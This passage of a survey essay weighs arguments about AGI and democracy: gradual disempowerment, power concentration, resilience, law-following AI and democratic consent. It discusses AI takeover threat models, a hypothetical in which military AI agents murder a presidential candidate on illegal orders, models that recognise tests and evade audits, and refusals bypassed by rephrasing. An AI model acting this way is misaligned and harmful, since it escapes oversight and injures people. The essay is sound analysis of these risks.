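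This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss why resistance might fail, and Duvenaud expects much political conflict. However, they don't explain when resistance would succeed, so their argument establishes a danger but does little to show how likely it is.

### Would competition punish states that keep rights?

In response to the hope that citizens will resist, Duvenaud argues that competition between states will put any government that tolerates resistance at too great a disadvantage. He explains the history of democracy through the same kind of competition. In his account, Prussia began educating ordinary people in the 1700s because armies with muskets were beating knights and badly armed peasants, and musketeers needed some schooling. The elite disliked the idea, but competition left them no real choice. If competition once forced rulers to give their subjects more power,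 it could also force them to take that power back when people are no longer useful.

Duvenaud goes further and says that states which let citizens take a meaningful part in government would probably have a "competitive disadvantage". People without jobs would live on payments from the state, and they could become richer only by campaigning for a larger share. If the total were fixed, each group's gain would be another's loss. He imagines 30% or 40% of the population with time to protest all day and AI to help them organise, and thinks a state that allowed this would collapse. Governments would also have less reason to leave people alone. He believes Canada kept its pandemic lockdowns shorter than health officials wanted because the economy needed people at work. Truckers were then able to block the capital for weeks because they had trucks, which a fully automated country would not give them.

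Wiblin noticed a tension here, because citizens seem both too weak to defend their rights and strong enough to bring down the state. Duvenaud replied that their strength would provoke the crackdown. That could happen, but only if protest were very damaging to the state. If machines did nearly all the work, a march or a strike would interrupt less production than it does now, and the state might lose little by tolerating it.

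Much depends on how far rights slow a democracy's economic growth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dictatorship's economy grows by 20% a year and a rival democracy's by 19% because rights slow its growth by one percentage point. If they start equal, the dictatorship's economy will be about 9% larger after ten years, a gap the democracy could probably tolerate. If rights slow growth by five points, the gap will be about 53%. Duvenaud doesn't estimate the slowdown, and Wiblin doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to leave a leader no choice.

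Duvenaud accepts that leaders might see the danger and agree to avoid it. He describes people's influence falling while their ability to coordinate improves, partly thanks to AI, and he does not know whether they will coordinate in time. He also doubts that the process would stay gradual. He thinks citizens will most likely lose their connection to the state and the army slowly, until a faster takeover, such as a coup, becomes easy. Gradual disempowerment would then increase the chance of the seizure of power that Friederich fears.

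He told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, counting every route to it, including AI that disobeys. By doom he means the destruction of almost everything he values, whether or not everyone dies. He said his estimate would be only 5% or 10% if he thought a future full of competing machines was good in itself. Most of his pessimism therefore depends on a judgement about what would be worth having after people lose control.

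### Davidson's objections

Davidson (2025) accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes, that most people could gradually lose power. He doubts that everyone would lose it if AI did what people wanted.

Davidson first argues that people who lose their wages would still own their companies and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, those wages would fall towards the systems' running costs because it would be easy to make more systems, and a government could tax the remainder at more than 50%. To avoid depending on a new political decision every year, Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns.

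In the discussion below Davidson's notes, Kulveit replied that property and taxation both rely on the state, so more would depend on the state just as citizens lost influence over it. His later essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, observes that ownership is often just a database entry that has value only while a government is willing to enforce it. Davidson answered that people's incomes already depend completely on the state. But people who lose their savings today can go back to work, which they could not do if their labour were worthless. Duvenaud also doubts that existing owners would keep up. England's landed aristocrats had wealth and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they still missed most of the new fortunes.

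Davidson makes a similar case about culture. AI might produce most films, books and arguments, but people would still be the paying audience, and they would copy neighbours who flourished and avoid what had ruined others. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what the audience wants. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money already influence the opinions of some of the richest people in the world.

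The two sides disagree most about who would lose power. Davidson expects a few dozen people to control the leading states and AI companies, and cannot see why they would compete so hard that they lost control themselves. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to strike a deal. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large organisations, whose leaders often serve the institution more than they direct it. If government AI is loyal to the state as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever the AI produces. If it is loyal to the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship. Kulveit points out that Britain's government still acts in the king's name, though the king decides almost nothing.

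The British example is weaker than it looks because, as one reader replied, kings did not lose power quietly or unnoticed: Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, others overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. Davidson also asks why officials would not see what was happening and change the AI's goals. Another co-author of the paper answered that they might see it and go ahead anyway. A leader might accept a bargain that brings a century of wealth and power and then hands everything to the AI, and rivals might have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

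Davidson also objects that a slow decline gives people time to study the problem as it develops and use powerful AI to solve it, whereas a coup may be irreversible before anyone can respond. He thinks a halfway condition, in which AI is slightly unfaithful to people's interests for decades, would be unstable, because millions of AI researchers could work on correcting it. This is a good reason to expect some response, but it is less reassuring if nobody can tell that the decline has begun. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control of the armed forces might escape detection until people had already given up their authority. Noticing the decline may not be enough either. Duvenaud says many people saw the First World War coming but failed to prevent it.

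Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He says people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to let AI govern could be a grave mistake if it was well aligned with human interests. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. Duvenaud partly agrees. He expects a good future to involve handing over most decisions, provided that people would approve of the results if asked. Approval is too weak a test for a democracy, because contented people may have no way to act if they change their minds. Voters can delegate decisions to AI and still have democratic control as long as they can take those decisions back.

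Davidson guesses that disempowerment of all humans, with technical alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He reached this view after trying to make the strongest case against it. In his scenario, about 20 leading developers in several rival blocs sell AI that flatters its users because it is more popular than honest AI. Politicians and executives use it too, so no adviser warns them, and the people who insist on honest AI own less than 1% of the world's wealth. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

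Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls an AI system aligned if it does roughly what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that is not terrible. An AI that flatters a prime minister could be aligned by this definition. Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment would not happen if AI were aligned in the sense of reliably protecting everyone's long-term interests.

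### What rule by a few means for everyone else

Davidson's estimate is much less comforting to an ordinary citizen than to a head of government. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of extreme power concentration and a 1% chance that all humans lose power. A president who expects to be among the few who hold power faces a 1% risk of losing control, while a nurse or a bus driver faces 11%. If Davidson is right, the nurse still faces that risk, but would most likely lose control to other people rather than to a machine.

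Human rulers have some reason to keep humanity alive, and they can change their minds or share what they have. Some might govern generously. But if citizens cannot remove them, the society is still a dystopia, even if it is prosperous.

Citizens could also lose influence without anybody breaking the law. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people might lose power while the owners and controllers of AI keep theirs. Without planning anything, this elite could let competition, automation and cultural change run their course while legislatures kept sitting and courts kept hearing cases. Safeguards against coups might never be triggered, because nobody would have given an illegal order.

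This also limits Davidson's point about taxation, because a government that can tax AI income may stop wanting to share the proceeds once it no longer needs its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues for passing the law before that happens. The slow pace that Davidson finds reassuring helps only if citizens act while they still have influence.

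### Measuring the loss

Research in 2026 has concentrated on defining disempowerment precisely enough to detect it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to study decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any one member would end that ability.

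A five-person board that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people, and the other nine need at least one AI vote. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how many members such coalitions need, who belongs to them and how decisive power is distributed.

They identify three ways people can lose influence: fewer people may take part, AI systems may gain decision-making power, or AI may control which options reach the people who decide. The housing minister faces the third problem, which counting votes would miss because people could still hold all five seats on the board. In the model, the process ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a machine, one person or a handful of officials, so the model covers both rule by a few, as in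 Davidson, and the loss of everyone's power.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures a person's loss from using an AI adviser as the gap between what they could have achieved alone and what they achieve with its advice, judged by the goals they began with. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects such losses to the economy, where teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even when the teams' output reflects human values less well.

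None of this shows that citizens of any democracy are already losing power to AI. Figures on how widely people use AI cannot settle the question because, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, they do not separate uses that give people more power from uses that give them less. A programmer who lets AI write all the code, for example, may simply be getting more done. Citizens also have less power today than it may seem, since a majority of voters cannot reliably get a particular data centre switched off.

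A more direct test would be whether citizens can take a decision back from AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they still have the expertise to do this. If a court ordered a benefits agency to stop letting AI decide claims, the agency would need enough trained staff to decide them itself. If it had dismissed those staff years earlier, it could be unable to obey the ruling even if it fully accepted it.

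## The view that good governance makes these outcomes much less likely

The writers who trust governance most accept that AGI could help a leader seize power or leave citizens with little influence. They think a free society can make both outcomes much less likely by changing its laws and institutions as the technology spreads, and by setting up several safeguards so that the failure of one does limited harm. None of them estimates how far the risk would fall. Their case depends on how particular safeguards work, and a safeguard that stops terrorists may do nothing to stop a president from seizing power.

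### A state that is neither too strong nor too weak

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only while state and society are about equally powerful. A state that is too weak cannot keep order or protect rights, and one that is too strong suppresses its citizens. The corridor between these extremes is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power. A country stays in it only if its people keep demanding effective government while resisting officials who overreach.

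Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AGI could push a country out of the corridor by making the state either too strong or too weak. A government with AGI could monitor and predict individuals' behaviour in real time. But if AGI spread faster among private groups than among officials, criminals could hide money in structures too complex for inspectors to follow, create false identities or organise an insurgency.

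In the corridor view, the state has to become more capable while citizens become better able to resist it. Someone who worried only about coups might want to keep AGI away from the government altogether, but a government without AGI may be unable to enforce the law in a country where AGI is widespread.

Bullock and colleagues recommend countering surveillance with privacy-enhancing technologies, such as systems that analyse encrypted data without decrypting it. A health ministry could then count cases of a disease without learning who has it. To prevent control from becoming concentrated inside government, they want agencies to combine AI with human administrators who keep real oversight, and they want more research into how AI systems reach their decisions. Competition law would also have to change to prevent a few companies from dominating the market. They emphasise preparation most, and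 say governments should use forecasts, threat modelling and small local trials to find out how their institutions might fail before AGI puts them under strain.

Preparation matters partly because some laws are tolerable only while officials enforce them loosely. In 2022 Tesla recalled an update to its driving software because it let cars roll slowly past stop signs. The software had learned the habit from human drivers, who often do this at empty junctions, where police can use their judgement about whom to stop. If AGI enforced every law against everyone as strictly as this one was enforced against Tesla, a democracy could become oppressive without passing any new laws. Legislators can avoid this by rewriting laws that depend on loose enforcement before they automate enforcement, and Bullock and colleagues think automation may push them to do so.

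Better AI could also make a state fairer. The US tax agency audits many people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for rule-based software to check. These audits fall heavily on Black single mothers. A more capable system could also examine the complicated returns of the rich. This would strengthen tax enforcement where it is now weak, without giving the state any new power over people on low incomes.

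Bullock and colleagues find a hopeful precedent in industrialization. Factory work made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and early twentieth-century democracies responded with social security and collective bargaining. But governments made those concessions to people whose work they needed. AGI would reduce that need, so governments may face less pressure to write new protections into law.

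### Many defences instead of one barrier

A government can counter misuse through nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain a dangerous capability, or resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that democracies should rely mainly on resilience. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Their argument builds on their earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed society, rather than to a separate species.

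Nonproliferation has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Even so, it has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no equivalent of uranium. The main techniques are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those the public can use. Some of these public models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

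Restricting the leading companies would therefore gain a few months. To gain more time, a government would have to control open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps limit where researchers may work. A breakthrough that made powerful models cheap to train could still defeat all these controls, leaving a country that had relied on them with little other protection.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about the powers a government would acquire in the process. They consider a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens toolmakers instead of wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency orders. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who released such software. Courts and later officials reversed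 these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Resilience can reduce the danger of power concentration as well as misuse, because a country whose hospitals and power stations can survive an attack has less reason to give officials emergency powers after one.

To improve computer security, Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to search for weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which often cannot defend themselves. They would also extend bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, beyond technology companies. To guard against biological attacks, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and report the gaps they find.

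The best evidence for this view comes from software testing. For years, automated tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Still, for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

Several partial defences can protect better than one strong defence. If screening, control of materials, police work and medical response each stopped half of the attacks that reached them, and each failed independently, together they would stop about 94% of attacks (1 − 0.5^4), slightly more than a single defence that stopped 90%. If one of the four stopped working, the other three would still stop about 88%, whereas losing a sole defence would leave no protection.

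The comparison with software is less reassuring for biology, because engineers can repair systems and restore data after a computer worm, but nobody can bring back people killed in an engineered pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan's biological defences also include chokepoints, since screening orders and tracking materials limit who can obtain something dangerous. In effect, they favour controls on physical materials and equipment over controls on AI models, which mostly lack such chokepoints. It is a separate question whether these controls can work without watching everyone.

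Resilience also requires much more from a government than a ban does. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to warn thousands of hospitals and small businesses about new threats. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this, and blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. Both they and people who favour stronger restrictions support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but the federal government had taken no concrete action even on these when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote. Restrictions are tempting to presidents, who can impose them alone, for example under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industry. Kapoor and Narayanan make a good case that resilience would work better than restrictions if a government carried it out, but they are much less confident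 that the US government will do so.

### How much time slow adoption buys

A democracy is more likely to build these defences if AI changes society slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of social change. For instance, AI may find promising drugs in days, but clinical trials take years.

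Kapoor and colleagues published the essay in November 2026 to announce STABL, a research organisation that will study such bottlenecks. They place themselves between two groups. The first, which includes many heads of AI companies and some of their fiercest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The second wants to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, so they would ask both why drug trials are slow and how to make them faster. They want a broad range of defences against AI's dangers, of which alignment is only one, and they consider resilience the most neglected.

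Slow adoption helps most against gradual disempowerment. If a tax office takes ten years to hand its work to AI, citizens have time to notice and several elections in which to object. It helps much less against misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Slow adoption can also delay defences. A criminal can use a new model on the day it appears, while a hospital may need a year to buy and install the tools that would stop the attack.

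A determined leader could also remove some bottlenecks. Armies adopt new equipment slowly in peacetime, but a president who feared a rival's robots could order commanders to adopt it faster.

How long the bottlenecks last depends partly on whether AI takes over AI research, which could speed up later progress. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test for it repeatedly. In their first tests, they gave leading AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But they also report rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so a democracy that counted on decades of slow change would be taking a large risk.

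### More than one laboratory

Resilience is a defence against many moderately powerful attackers, but it helps little if one organisation controls a system far stronger than anyone else's. Some researchers therefore want to divide authority over the most advanced AI before that happens.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on deep learning, proposed in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that several countries back an international network of laboratories to research safe AI and defences against dangerous AI. His main concern is rogue AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to.

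The same arrangement could also help protect against human rulers who abuse their power. If public laboratories in Canada, France and Japan each had a system nearly as good as the best, and a president seized control of one, the other two countries could still resist. Voters in each country could also replace the government that oversaw their laboratory.

For this to work, the laboratories would have to stay close behind the leading companies in capability, despite those companies' enormous budgets. Otherwise they could study AGI but not counter it. They would also have to share enough research to keep up with one another while remaining separate enough that nobody could capture them all at once. Ten laboratories under a single director would still be one centre of power. Each additional laboratory would also give thieves and would-be rulers another target.

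Independent auditors divide authority differently, by giving courts and legislators information that an operator might prefer to hide. Google's short-lived ethics board had no such role. A useful auditor would need a legal right to inspect the model and its records, funding the operator could not cut, and a regulator or court with a duty to act on the auditor's findings. Audits are most useful against hidden loyalties and unsafe systems, but do little against an operator powerful enough to ignore the findings without consequence. They also become less reliable if a model can recognize a test.

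### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Friederich fears that an obedient AGI would carry out orders that soldiers and officials might refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose training AI systems to refuse such orders too. A law-following AI is loyal to its operator, but only within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which may obey many laws but breaks the law whenever this benefits its operator and the risk is worth taking.

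The main example is a US president in 2032 who is losing an election and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the other candidate. The agents take control of the candidate's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge, leaving clues that point to foreign hackers. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to disobey this order. If the agents had the same duty and had learned to follow it, the president would have to find people willing to commit the murder, and any of them might reveal the plot.

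The proposal also covers abuses far less serious than a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to keep their eyesight. To punish the prisoner for being rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the treatment. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but if an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant US civil rights law applies only to persons, the state may be immune, and the system had deceived the medical staff. Human officials also have a personal reason to obey the law, since they can go to prison or lose their jobs, whereas an AI henchman would take into account only the consequences for its operator.

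Language models can already read statutes and court decisions, so programmers don't need to translate each rule into code, as lawyers once assumed they would. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest training AI to follow the law in general and to consult human lawyers in hard cases. They care much more about AI obeying the constitution and laws against murder than laws against jaywalking. In early 2025, OpenAI already instructed its models, in its published rules, to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic instructed its model Claude to prefer answers that avoid illegal activity, though O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how well the models followed these instructions.

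They do not expect the market to provide such systems on its own, because some customers would prefer an AI that would break the law for them. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), whose *The Law-Following AI Framework* critiques the proposal's legal basis and technical feasibility, identifies a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that lack legal personality.

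O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI agents to pass a test of law-following before being deployed in sensitive government work. Courts could also cancel orders issued by an AI agent willing to break the law for its user, and chipmakers might one day build chips that run only certified agents.

The claim that obedient AGI offers no resistance is true of an AGI that obeys its operator unconditionally, but developers could also build one that obeys its operator on everything except crimes. Such a system needs no grand goals of its own, which is an advantage over Friederich's symbiotic AGI. It would also be easier to correct. If following privacy law made it keep doctors from tracing an epidemic, for example, parliament could change the law.

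O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a developer's own values as a guide for AI, for a similar reason. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and many people concluded that such products reflected their makers' politics. Laws are imperfect too, but citizens can vote out the people who make them, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

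### When rulers change the law or the machine

The power to change the law is also the proposal's biggest weakness, because a ruler with a majority can use it. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Many Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber. A law-following AI in the German civil service would have had to decide whether a law passed under those conditions was valid. If it decided the law was valid, it would have carried out the decrees that followed.

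Constitutions can make this harder by protecting some rights from ordinary majorities, but someone still has to interpret them. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting AI rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach bizarre conclusions and act on them. They also consider having it predict how a court would rule, in which case it would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge. But courts never rule on many of the rules that bind a president. US presidents also have authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, so a president might issue an interpretation that permits the act the AI ought to refuse.

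Courts create their own problem if a single judge can change the behaviour of every government AI at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such cases first. That would make one corrupt or eccentric judge much less dangerous, but it would not stop a president who had spent years appointing loyal judges everywhere. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their ideas without presenting a consensus.

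A ruler who cannot change the law may try to have loyal engineers retrain a law-following AI to obey illegal orders. A test before deployment would catch this only if the system had to pass again after every change and the testers did not answer to the ruler. Using chips to control which AI agents can run has the same weakness, because it protects the public only while someone other than the ruler decides which agents are allowed.

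Law-following AI would still make a seizure of power harder. Instead of just giving a secret order, a president would need engineers, computing time and a way to get past the testers, which would take time and leave evidence. Like other safeguards, law-following AI would be less effective against a patient government that took control of the courts, the testers and the AI's training one after another.

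This view also depends on AI systems reliably doing what they were trained to do. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that current techniques often fail to ensure this, and a system that usually refuses illegal orders may accept one if the operator can keep rephrasing it.

Law-following AI offers the least protection against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any illegal order. Once citizens' labour is no longer needed, preserving their incomes and bargaining power would require other measures, such as new taxes or public ownership.

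### What has to be true

The view that governance greatly reduces these dangers depends heavily on how quickly democracies can correct their mistakes. If a country needs three years to turn a serious incident into a working remedy, and developers replace their best systems every six months, the remedy will arrive six generations of systems later. It may still help if the first incidents are small. To prevent an engineered pandemic or a permanent seizure of power, democracies would have to rely much more on testing before deployment than they do for ordinary products.

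The view also depends on there being more than one centre of power. The calculation that four weak defences stop 94% of attacks holds only if an attacker has to defeat each one separately. This is plausible for a terrorist, because deceiving a company that sells DNA does not help them evade the police. It is much less plausible for a president who appoints the auditors, funds the public laboratory and chooses the engineers who retrain the government's AI. Four safeguards that one person can disable may protect the public little better than a single safeguard. Good governance should therefore reduce misuse by outsiders more reliably than the danger from the government itself.

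Finally, the state has to be able to act, which is hard to combine with divided power. The veto points that Kapoor and Narayanan blame for America's weak defences also slow a president who tries to dismantle the courts. Removing them to protect hospitals faster might make it easier for someone to seize power later.

The conflict is less severe than it looks, because some kinds of state capacity give officials little power over citizens. A government can protect people by repairing hospital software or stockpiling vaccines without learning more about them or gaining new ways to punish them. Surveillance and automated policing, by contrast, increase both what a government knows about people and its means of punishing them. A democracy could quickly expand the first kind of capacity while keeping every check on the second, but its legislators would still have to pass budgets and make agencies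 cooperate, which is the ordinary work that Kapoor and Narayanan say the United States does badly.

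## The view that a democracy should delay or refuse AGI

Law-following AI, outside audits and better-defended hospitals are ways to make AGI safer if somebody builds it. Other writers think a democracy has to decide first whether AGI should be built at all. In their view, citizens do not control a technology if they can influence how it arrives but cannot stop it. Some want to delay or forbid AGI, while others insist only that the public should choose.

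### Public input and public consent

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI. Lazar is a philosopher, and Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They think public debate has focused on guardrails (rules that limit the harm AI does) and skipped the question of whether people want AGI. AGI would change everyone's work, politics and culture, yet a few people at a few companies are deciding to build it. Even a public-spirited company board cannot represent everyone affected.

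Lazar and Pascal therefore want explicit public approval of AGI, which they call a "democratic greenlight". Consultations like those Anthropic and Meta have run do not provide it. A company might ask a thousand citizens how its model should discuss religion while deciding alone to train a far more powerful one. The public's interests will also sometimes conflict with investors', for example over what data to train on, and Lazar and Pascal expect the investors to win once they have put in tens of billions of dollars. If the public did approve AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public developer working alongside the private ones.

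Advocates of delaying or refusing AGI cite human cloning as evidence that societies can stop a technology. The precedent offers them only some support, because cloning a person brings little profit and no military advantage, so governments gave up almost nothing by banning it. AGI could bring a great deal of both profit and military advantage.

### Disruption whoever is in charge

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, gives a reason to refuse AGI no matter who runs it. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from his Keep The Future Human, argues that even perfectly controlled AGI would do great damage, much of it through permitted uses. Companies would replace workers to save money, and governments would want the systems for surveillance and weapons. Developers can train a model to refuse to help build a bomb, but that doesn't protect a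 worker whose employer replaces them with a cheaper machine. Aguirre also doubts that regulators would forbid companies to automate. He thinks people might adapt if they had much more time.

For each danger, Aguirre asks whether AGI would make it possible on a new scale, whether anyone would benefit from it, and whether existing institutions would prevent it. Better government can change the answer to the third question. His case is therefore strong where no known policy would work in time, and weaker where a policy exists but legislators have not adopted it.

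Even a well-meaning democracy might cause a catastrophe by building AGI, because its rivals might attack to stop it. Suppose it is about to complete an AGI and promises to use it only for medicine. Its rivals cannot be sure that the system will obey. They have a reason to sabotage or attack the project in either case, since a disobedient system would threaten them all and an obedient one would threaten any country without an equivalent. Aguirre thinks no existing institution could develop such a system without provoking an attack. There is some reason to doubt this, since the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and no great-power war followed. But the Soviet Union could expect to build its own bomb, whereas Aguirre thinks the winner of an AGI race would have to stop everyone else from finishing.

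Aguirre proposes stopping short of AGI. He would cap the computation for any one system at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running it. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers had been careful. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of those properties. For instance, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be superhuman at that task without being general or acting on its own.

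### Two ideas of legitimacy

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the journalist Garrison Lovely publicly disagreed about what democratic control of AI requires. Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand decisions to superintelligent AI eventually, and thought that in some circumstances it should. Amodei called government by AI a "terrible idea", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*, and said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished this from automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing medicines, which he thinks could bring large benefits. He also said he had consistently written that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI.

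Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology. He asked Amodei whether any country's public would choose to develop a general substitute for its own labour, and whether a referendum or a citizens' assembly would permit AI that improves itself.

Lovely also thinks Amodei's timetable would bring in democratic involvement too late. In February Amodei suggested that elected governments might one day contribute to the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, but said he would not do this yet because legislating is so slow. In September he told CBS that he could accept some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, though arranging it would take years. He has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, so if both forecasts are right,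 it would arrive before the oversight was in place.

Amodei would not simply hand the technology to Washington, because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. Friederich has the same worry about operators, and Lovely's argument does not remove it. But in his reluctance to wait for legislators, Amodei puts efficiency ahead of legitimacy, at least for now.

Lovely's claim that nobody voted for AGI is harder to judge. Americans elected an administration that rejects a slowdown, but *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Wanting slower progress is also different from wanting none. Democracies usually let people invent things and regulate them afterwards, but they require approval before a company sells a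 new medicine or builds a nuclear reactor, because correcting a mistake later may be impossible. Lovely's demand for prior consent is most convincing if mistakes with AGI could also be impossible to correct.

### An assembly to set the pace

Governments could ask for consent through a referendum, a parliamentary vote or a citizens' assembly. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes these assemblies, describes them as groups of everyday people, chosen by lottery to be broadly representative, who deliberate until a large majority can agree.

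*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Its members would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would influence companies and governments without coercion, by giving each a credible reason to believe that the others were also holding back.

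Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang use the "stag hunt", a game theory scenario named after a story by Rousseau, to explain why this might be enough. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so hunters go after a hare only if they fear that someone else will. Similarly, the United States and China might both prefer a safe pace but race because neither trusts the other.

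Whether trust can bring about a slowdown depends on the payoffs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Slowing down is then the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. A trusted witness could raise that estimate from 40% to 80% and change the decision without threatening anyone. But if racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, and trust no longer helps. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which countries can escape only by changing the payoffs, for example with penalties. President Trump, whom Hendrix quotes as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", seems to see the race this way. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead is worth little if racing may ruin the leader too. The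 choice therefore depends largely on whether governments believe that AGI is dangerous to the country that builds it.

The assembly would also need reliable information. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, but Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who are hired by a company and apply that company's risk thresholds could reassure a rival government. Citizens chosen by lottery could judge how much risk is acceptable, but they would need technical staff to inspect a data centre, and China or the United States could refuse to let those staff in.

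DemocracyNext objects that no public authority has the power to enforce a global assembly's decisions, and prefers to build public engagement locally. Smaller assemblies have met, however, including four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens that took part in the European Commission's conference on the future of Europe in 2021 and 2022. Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota cited these panels as a precedent when they called for a global assembly on AI in Fortune (2023). *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that by March 2025 organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, which would first discuss climate change.

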